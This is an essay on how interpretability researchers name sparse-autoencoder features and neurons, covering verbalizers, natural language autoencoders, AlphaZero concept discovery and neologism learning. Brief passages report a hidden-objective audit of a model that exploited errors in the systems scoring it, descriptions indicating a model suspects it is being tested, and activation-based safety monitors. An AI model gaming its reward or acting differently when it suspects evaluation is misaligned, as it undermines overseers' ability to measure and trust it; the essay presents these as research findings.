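The label is correct for two of the four texts, which is no better than guessing. With only the first and last texts, it would score 100%. Random text rarely mentions coffins, so a test that compares a feature's strongest examples with random text is nearly as easy as that two-text test.

### Which features and which sentences?

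In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) describe a pipeline for labelling SAE units and the choices it involves. They trained an SAE with 12,288 units on an embedding model's output for about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, with 32 units active for each sentence. They kept only units whose directions differed enough from the others. For each of these, they gave GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences with the highest activation and asked for their common pattern. If GPT-4o-mini found no clear pattern, it marked the unit "Unlabelable". Otherwise it wrote a label and chose a category, such as entity, topic or syntax. None of the pipeline's three stages tests the label on new sentences.

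With 32 of the 12,288 units active at a time, the average unit is active on about 9,900 of the sentences. GPT-4o-mini saw only the ten most extreme of these, which may not be typical. It was also asked for a common pattern, which encourages it to find one.

One unit was strongly active on "Rosetta is the name of a lightweight dynamic translator" and "Okafor attended Rosemont Elementary." Its label is "Rosetta & Rose Entities", and it is in the category for entities. But a piece of software and a school have little in common as entities, and the unit may just respond to words that begin with "Rose". The label isn't exactly wrong, but it suggests that the unit responds to a kind of entity rather than a spelling.

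Researchers also use labels to decide which features to look at. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring about 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. That is too many to display, so the tool starts from a list of words. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another has 1,683 academic subjects. By default, the tool shows a feature only if its automatic label is similar enough in meaning to a word on the list. A search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News.

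This is a sensible way to make a huge dictionary manageable, but it turns inside-out discovery back into an outside-in search. The SAE may have learned a category that nobody had thought of, but a user will not see it unless its label resembles a word somebody already had in mind. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic labels.

The choice of text can produce a convincing but misleading label even when a person reads the examples carefully. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this for neurons in an early language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another collection seemed to share a different one. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary collection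 covers. If a neuron responds to both song lyrics and legal terms, for example, a researcher who uses a collection of songs will see only the lyrics. The label will fit every example, and the mistake will show only when someone tests the label on text such as contracts.

### One meaning or several?

Another of Shin and Kim's units is active on sentences about Ajax the football club, a ship called Ajax and Ajax the Greek hero. They describe it as polysemantic, since these are three different things. But one could also say the unit has a single meaning, the word "Ajax". Both descriptions fit the same sentences and activations.

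In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire similarly note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the researcher counts as one concept. They mention a neuron for Colorado that occasionally plays a role for "tornado" instead. The two meanings seem unrelated, but the words share an ending.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including Inception v1's neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata thinks weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture made its neurons look more chaotic than they were. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is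 right, much of the case for replacing neurons with learned dictionaries came from researchers' failure to find the right descriptions for neurons.

The opposite danger is that a flexible enough namer can find a common theme in almost any set of inputs. For example, "things people can sit in" covers cars, baths and juries. A single description is therefore useful only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to inputs the namer has not seen.

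### How well do labels predict?

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and they also checked whether the neuron had the causal role the label implied. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. OpenAI's score rewards predictions that rise and fall with the neuron's activation, so a label could score well without getting the concept's boundaries right.

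The labels on SAE features have caused similar trouble. In AxBench, SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting concepts, mostly because the features were chosen by their automatic labels.

The best results from 2026 are much better. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, by running experiments on each neuron instead of only reading its top examples. A language model given only a neuron's description could then distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

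This is impressive, but it would still leave many false alarms for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions from its description are wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In 100,000 passages, the neuron fires in 100, and the description correctly picks out 95 of them. It also wrongly picks out 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picks out make the neuron fire.

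Two of their other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, they switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then put back activity that a language model had simulated from the description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In the other test, a language model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that fitted the examples only by accident would be unlikely to produce such text.

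These results are for strong activations, and the evidence is weaker for the rest of a neuron's range. But weak activations seem to matter less. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

### The sentiment neuron

A name can also be accurate but misleading. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this one unit classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews, respectively. They named the unit the "sentiment neuron".

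The network learned to distinguish positive from negative reviews without labels, and people often cite it as a case of a network discovering a human concept by itself. But the researchers used labels to find the unit that tracks this distinction. They had trained a classifier on reviews marked positive or negative, noticed that it relied on surprisingly few units, and looked into why. If another unit tracked a distinction just as important to the network, but nobody had a labelled dataset for it, this method would not have revealed that unit.

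The name "sentiment neuron" was useful because it suggested an experiment in which the unit's value is fixed and the network generates reviews. But calling it "the" sentiment neuron also implies that the network represents sentiment only there. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier did almost as well, and sometimes better, with this neuron removed. A classifier given 100 random neurons could beat one given the sentiment neuron alone. So the network represented sentiment in many places, and this unit was only the most convenient place to read it. A more accurate but less memorable name might have been "a neuron that tracks approval in product reviews".

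### Names from a fixed list

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) chose feature names from a list of 20,000 common English words, whereas the sentiment neuron could have been given any name. They trained an SAE on the image activations of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions and so places images and words in the same space. They then compared each feature's direction with CLIP's activation for every word on the list and named the feature after the word with the highest cosine similarity.

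This avoids asking anyone for an opinion, and it needs no examples. It also means that every feature gets a name from the list, however poor the best match is. Rao and colleagues show what happens to two features when the list changes:

| Words available | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| The original list | bridge | bridge |
| With "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" added | arch bridge | suspension bridge |
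| With "bridge" removed | prague | lisbon |

The features are the same in all three rows. The names from the original list hide a distinction that the SAE found. With "bridge" removed from the list, the names are worse but oddly informative, since Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge. Someone who saw only the name "prague" would probably conclude that CLIP had a category for the city.

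Rao and colleagues also asked people whether the images that most activated a feature shared a concept, and whether the name fitted. Features whose directions were far from every word on the list were rated less consistent. Rao and colleagues suggest that some of these features do not correspond to any concept a person could interpret. That may well be true, but people would see no pattern in either a random mixture of images or images that share something for which they had no concept, so the study could not distinguish the two.

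A language model that writes free-form labels is not limited to a list, but it tends to use short phrases and familiar topics, which it learned to do from human text. The limits of the fixed list are at least visible, because anyone can read the list, add a word and see which names change.

### What activates a feature and what it does

All these labels describe what makes a feature active, except where researchers went on to intervene. A label can instead describe what the feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their methods strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more likely. A cheaper one uses the table $W_U$ with which the model converts its final activations into a score for each token. If $\phi$ is the feature's direction, then

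$$s = W_U\,\phi$$

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model writes a label from the tokens with the highest scores.

A feature's label can differ depending on whether it is based on the feature's inputs or its effects on the output. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature would be labeled "apostrophes" based on its inputs, and something like "the next token is 's'" based on its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that input-based labels often failed to describe what a feature did when they steered with it. Output-based labels described this better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall. Output-based labels also helped them find texts that activated features that had seemed dead, because they could use the labels to choose which texts to try.

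Labels based on outputs are closer to what Buzsáki wanted, because they describe what the network does with a feature and not only what an experimenter can match it to. The comparison is limited, since Buzsáki's animals learn from the consequences of their actions, while this method measures only a feature's effect on the next token. Somebody also still has to look at the list of tokens and decide what they have in common.

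The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, also describes activations in terms of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens uses an average of such tables to read out concepts at a model's intermediate layers. The average is very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that discards groups of activations that give poor readouts, then filters out tokens that seem spurious. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But "poor" and "spurious" are judgments about which readouts make sense, so it might discard an unfamiliar category along with the noise.

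Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons for safety work using both kinds of information: the passages that activated each neuron, its automatic description and a Jacobian-lens readout of what it contributed. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. In AxBench, SAE features chosen by label had steered poorly. AxBench is a different test, but the contrast fits the idea that labels work better for steering when they take effects into account.

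### Translating activations into text

Some recent methods skip the list of features and turn an activation directly into sentences. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained on a large set of questions and answers to respond to open-ended questions about activations. Researchers call such a model a verbalizer. These methods seem to avoid many of the choices in naming, because nobody has to select features, collect examples or settle on a short phrase.

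However, a fluent answer might not come from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked this with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has. They compared a trained verbalizer with an ordinary copy of the same language model that saw the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 0.64. With Ministral, the verbalizer averaged 0.61 and the copy 0.68. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the model beyond the text the model was reading.

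They then trained a model on invented facts about fictional people's countries, foods and hobbies. A verbalizer without this training got every question wrong, although the model being studied had learned the answers. Next, they trained the verbalizer on the facts but not the model being studied. A faithful translation would have contained none of the facts, but the verbalizer still named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, using what it had learned in its own training.

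Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an attempt to keep the text tied to the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, writes a description of an activation $h$. The other, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

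$$L = \|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

This resembles an SAE, with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of active units. Nobody has to provide correct descriptions, because a description is good if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

The researchers used the method to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly gave the user's first language as Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers looked for training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and found some. They could also change "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and use the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions to change the model's choice of rhyme. This worked about half the time.

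The descriptions also helped when AI agents repeated the hidden-objective audit in place of human teams. Agents given the autoencoder's descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAE features did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, that the model was exploiting known errors in the systems that scored it. Sentences can express such a combination even if no single unit represents it.

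However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit and had learned from the same training documents, so it might have been drawing on that knowledge instead of reading the activation. Li and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. But an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of the scoring systems, which suggests that the activations mattered. Whether the verbalizer read the activation may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

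### Where the naming went

Natural language autoencoders have no separate naming step, but human categories enter at the start of training. Untrained verbalizers write nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught theirs to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked Claude to list the four or five most important things a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and suggested kinds of things to mention, such as genre, register and narrative momentum. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries lasted through the rest of training.

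This first stage explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%, so it added a lot that was not in the summaries. But in early experiments without the first stage, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Training to rebuild the activation does not by itself produce English, because a private code would work just as well. The descriptions are readable because researchers started with readable text and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from it.

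I think a verbalizer hides the naming step more than it removes it. With an SAE, a critic can compare a feature's label with the texts that activate it and dispute the label. A verbalizer produces the description and the division into concepts together, so there is no unnamed feature to check the description against. The 20 to 40% of variation that the text doesn't capture might include concepts that are hard to put into words, and readers of the descriptions would not know they were missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this worry but say it has not been a barrier in their audits so far.

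The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they could not check claims about what the model believed by reading the text.

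The researchers therefore tested one such claim indirectly. A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing so, and the descriptions sometimes mentioned such a suspicion. These mentions became less common or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but weaker evidence that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right name for it, since a representation of "this looks like an exam question" might behave similarly.

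Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". "Thought" is the sort of inherited psychological word that Buzsáki complained about, and the experiments do not depend on the word.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless prioritised this approach. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, built up from interpretable components, and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such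 tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### Is a label only a hypothesis?

People who use automatic labels can answer much of this criticism by saying that a label is a hypothesis, and that replacing a wrong one doesn't change the feature. The two bridge features are an example. Rao and colleagues built an image classifier that uses only the values of their named features, so it would be just as accurate if every name were wrong. In Jørgensen and Hansen's study, matching SAE features to human-written tags made steering much better without changing the SAE.

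The objection is that people act on labels. Rao and colleagues did so themselves, with a classifier for land birds and water birds. In its training images, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the classifier could use the background as a shortcut. The researchers removed every feature whose name was unrelated to birds. Accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. The names helped here because they let people apply knowledge that the classifier lacked. But if a feature for ducks had been named "lake", the same procedure would have removed it.

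Whether a wrong label gets corrected depends on how people use it. In the Russian case, the description led to a search of the training data, which could have found nothing and so cast doubt on the description. A monitor that reads descriptions while a model is running allows much less opportunity for such a check, because it has to decide whether to raise an alarm from the description it has. Other language models also increasingly read the labels, and they may be prone to the same errors as the model that wrote them.

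The defence is weakest when researchers use labels to decide what to ignore. Somebody will probably investigate a harmless feature with an alarming label and find the mistake, but nobody will have a reason to revise the label if a harmful feature has a harmless one, as in Barez and colleagues' example of the safety team. The same applies to features that a pipeline marks as unlabelable. Some of them are probably noise, but a category that the network uses and people lack would be marked the same way.

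## Can people learn a network's concepts that have no existing name?

Language models are a poor place to look for categories that people lack, because they learn from human text. When a feature in a language model matches a human category, this may be because any capable system would have found that category, or because it was common in the training text.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better test. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays far better than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the program. They point out that earlier examples of human concepts in networks came from systems that had learned from human data and did not outperform people.

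### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses the network many times to explore how the game might continue. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network.

They treated a human concept as a small program that computes a number from a chess position. Many of these programs came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as material (the value of each side's remaining pieces), king safety and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted linear probes for every concept at every layer, and repeated this on copies of the network saved during training.

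Probes found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth of 20 layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of pieces on each side. The resulting values for the knight, rook and other pieces settled close to those that beginners learn from books.

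The probes also left a lot unexplained. Their accuracy usually levelled off about halfway through the network, and for some concepts, including material and threats, it then fell. In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues conclude that their list of concepts covers only what the earlier layers do. The later layers may be choosing moves, or computing something that isn't on the list.

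A low probe score is hard to interpret. Stockfish's "threats" score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters, so a network that represented every threat but weighted them differently would still get a low probe score. Sometimes the errors are informative. McGrath and colleagues found that Black's queen could be captured in all 12 of the positions where the probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish's score. They think the network already accounts for the capture, whereas Stockfish's scoring function doesn't have to because its search can find it.

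Researchers found much of human chess knowledge in AlphaZero with the outside-in method, which starts from a list of known concepts. To look beyond that list, they also used an inside-out method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits the network's activations into parts without needing labels. Some of the parts were easy to interpret, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

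Some of what AlphaZero learns also varies from one training run to another. In a well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. In two of four runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. An unfamiliar habit found in one run may therefore be an accident of that run rather than a discovery about chess. The probe results were much more consistent when McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run.

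### Letting the network supply the contrast

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, so that they could teach them to people. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant.

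They started with positions where AlphaZero had learned something late in training. To find these, they compared two versions of the program, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other (enough to win about 61% of the points in a match), and kept positions where the two chose different moves.

From each position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play. Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and a line it had rated clearly worse, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

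$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the better and worse lines, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small favours directions that use few neurons. (The difference has to exceed some margin, since otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy every condition.)

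Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The preferred line gives (1, 3) and then (3, 4), and the worse line gives (2, 1) and then (1, 1). The first number is higher on the worse line at step one but higher on the preferred line at step two, so it can't separate the two lines by itself. The second number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so $v$ can use it alone.

Many directions would fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off after the first few good moves. They also reversed the inequality to cover cases where AlphaZero chooses a line because it avoids something.

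Most contrastive methods are outside-in because people choose the contrast. In Schut and colleagues' study, AlphaZero's search supplied both sides of the contrast, and nobody had to say how they differed. A forum post about the study, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates it to Burns's work on finding truth without labels, in which people still wrote the opposing answers. Schut and colleagues' method is much closer to inside-out discovery, though they still chose the layers and assumed that concepts are linear directions that involve few neurons.

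### Two filters

This procedure produces many directions, but most are useless because they either represent concepts people already have or apply only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first was teachability. For each direction, they found other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher along that direction than a worse line did, and called these positions the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

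The students that learned from prototypes improved much more than those that learned from random positions. They also improved more when the test used random positions. The prototypes were evidently good teaching material, but some of what the students learned from them was general chess skill rather than one particular concept.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and summarised each collection by a set of main directions. They then tried to rebuild each concept from $k$ directions of either set:

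$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 directions, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score measures whether a concept fits positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies, and it would still count as novel. The filter also reintroduces human chess as the standard for what to leave out. This is hard to avoid, because searching for concepts that people lack requires some account of the concepts they have.

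### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They did not name or describe the concepts. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each round had four puzzles per concept, and each player saw a different set of three or four concepts.

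| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The 2023 preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.) Across all the players, the score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, waited for a black pawn to attack it from h6, and only then retreated to e3. The only difference in the resulting position is that the pawn has advanced, which weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn still on h7.

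Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them for a long-term advantage is surprising in this position. The player called the approach useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as, roughly, using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term and preventive goals. That description could cover a large part of good chess, and they admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The player nevertheless went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

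All four players improved, but the evidence is thin. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The average is then less than three standard errors above zero, so the gain is probably real but less certain than the reported error implies.

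The grandmasters also had no control group, whereas the artificial students were compared with a group that learned from random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned that strange moves are often correct in these puzzles and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this strong look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to settle the question.

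The scoring also counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero chose it, so the score measures agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is so strong that its move is usually good, but a grandmaster's move might have been nearly as good and still counted as wrong. Rating the grandmaster's move and AlphaZero's with another strong engine would show how much the players' chess had improved.

The players never had to say which puzzles belonged together, so even a large, well-controlled gain would not show whether they had learned AlphaZero's categories or only a general feel for how it plays. If they could sort new positions by concept, that would be much better evidence that they had learned the categories.

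People can get that feel without anyone looking inside a network. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players have since improved by breaking with traditional strategies. Both the Go players and the grandmasters learned from moves, and the concept vectors only determined which positions the grandmasters saw. It would be useful to know whether positions chosen more simply, such as those where AlphaZero and strong humans disagree, would have taught the grandmasters just as much.

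### Putting an engine's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues avoided words because any description would use ideas people already have. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to find descriptions anyway. They gave language models two groups of positions, one that follows from an engine's best move and one that follows from a weaker move, and asked for a "motif" that holds only in the first group. The models had to write the motif as a short computer program that returns true or false, so anyone could test it on new positions.

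The test included some difficult, nearly good positions, in which the player begins with the best move but makes a mistake later. Because these look much like the good positions, they expose motifs that separate the examples but have little to do with why one side is better, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position: good, bad, and nearly good.

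When Press and Golubev asked for motifs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. They then had it build a collection of motifs, testing each on 200,000 positions and keeping those more common when the player was winning. Its average rose to 29.6%, the best of eight models. Fifteen titled players preferred the resulting explanations in 60% of their choices, but the margin of error is about 49% to 71%, so they may not have had a real preference.

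Most of the motifs are familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, but a few are not. One counts only the pieces in the central block of squares from c3 to f6 and requires a two-point lead there. Another compares the share of each player's legal moves that would risk losing the piece that moves, and requires the opponent's share to be at least 12 percentage points higher. Chess players don't have a word for this last motif, but they can understand it from a one-sentence description, and the program defines it exactly.

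So a category can lack a name and still be easy to explain. But these motifs came from language models trained on human writing, and the engine supplied only the positions and evaluations. Press and Golubev say they did not test whether the motifs match the engine's internal reasoning.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should invent words, or neologisms, for concepts that have no existing name. They see interpretability as a communication problem between people and machines that categorize the world differently. A neologism could name either a machine's concept that people need to learn or a human concept that a machine needs to learn.

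They think new words would help with several problems, including finding the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much. Words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll", are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

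Familiar names also encourage researchers to see what they expect. Hewitt and colleagues would write the concept behind OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" as *sentiment* with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Buzsáki, by contrast, is content to keep old words if they get better definitions. The subscript is a compromise between coining a new word and keeping the old one, but it still suggests that the machine's concept is a kind of sentiment.

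Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections, including that the problem will disappear as models improve. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and software, so perhaps their concepts are converging on ours. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed as models approached human ability, but should widen once models surpass it. They also expect models to keep making mistakes that people can't understand, such as changing an answer completely because of one meaningless word.

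But a machine can overtake people without new concepts. Schut and colleagues note that it can also win by calculating more or by reasoning in new ways from knowledge people already have. The evidence from chess is mixed. Without human help, AlphaZero learned roughly the same values for the pieces that people use. This suggests that some concepts come from the game itself and that any good player will find them, though piece values are among the basics of chess.

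In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found signs of the opposite in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper ones. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. They may be right, but a fall in a probe's accuracy can also mean that the later layers store the same information in a form the probe can't read, or no longer carry it because the network has already used it. McGrath and colleagues suggest these explanations for similar falls in AlphaZero.

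Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe anything new. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the descriptions may be long, and that conversation would be very difficult if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This is a good argument for new words, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. If a paragraph of ordinary English can explain a machine's concept, people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, and the new word only saves time.

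The stronger claim requires a concept that no reasonable description captures. AlphaZero's concepts are the best candidates so far, because the researchers' descriptions of them were vague and the grandmasters seem to have learned something from examples. But nobody tested whether a better description would have worked as well. Coining a word for each concept also wouldn't have replaced the examples. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that people can learn only concepts just beyond what they already know.

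### Teaching a language model a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) puts the proposal into practice, mostly with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers the network receives as input for that token. Hewitt and colleagues added one new token, initialized its embedding as a copy of an ordinary word's, and trained only that embedding.

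For a word meaning "one sentence long", each training example was a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap, and then a one-sentence answer. Training adjusted the token's numbers until the token made such answers likely. The researchers did this for seven concepts, using 700 questions for each. On average, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

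They then asked Gemma what the words meant. It had seen only examples of each word in use, but it often gave a sensible answer. For example, it described a word trained to produce wrong answers as marking "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. A model can make up a definition, so they checked each one with a plug-in test, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with its definition to see whether the model behaved the same way.

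When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the one-sentence word, its suggestions included "lack". The word seemed unrelated, but they tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer", and Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, it replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new token, reducing the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means "brief" to the models but not to people.

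An odd word in that sentence isn't enough by itself to shorten the answers, since another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", had no effect on length. It is less clear how alien "lack" is, because a person given such a strange request might also guess that the answer should leave things out.

The other synonyms give more reason for caution. The next table shows the word each new token started from, four of the synonyms Gemma generated, and how much of the intended change the best of the four produced.

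| Trained concept | Starting word | Synonyms offered | Best effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |
| Wrong answer | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |

Many of these look like synonyms of the starting word. Training had changed how the token affected Gemma's answers, but the synonyms Gemma listed seem to come largely from what remained of the meaning of "accurate" or "single". Some of the apparent strangeness may therefore come from the researchers' choice of starting word, not from a difference between the model's concepts and ours.

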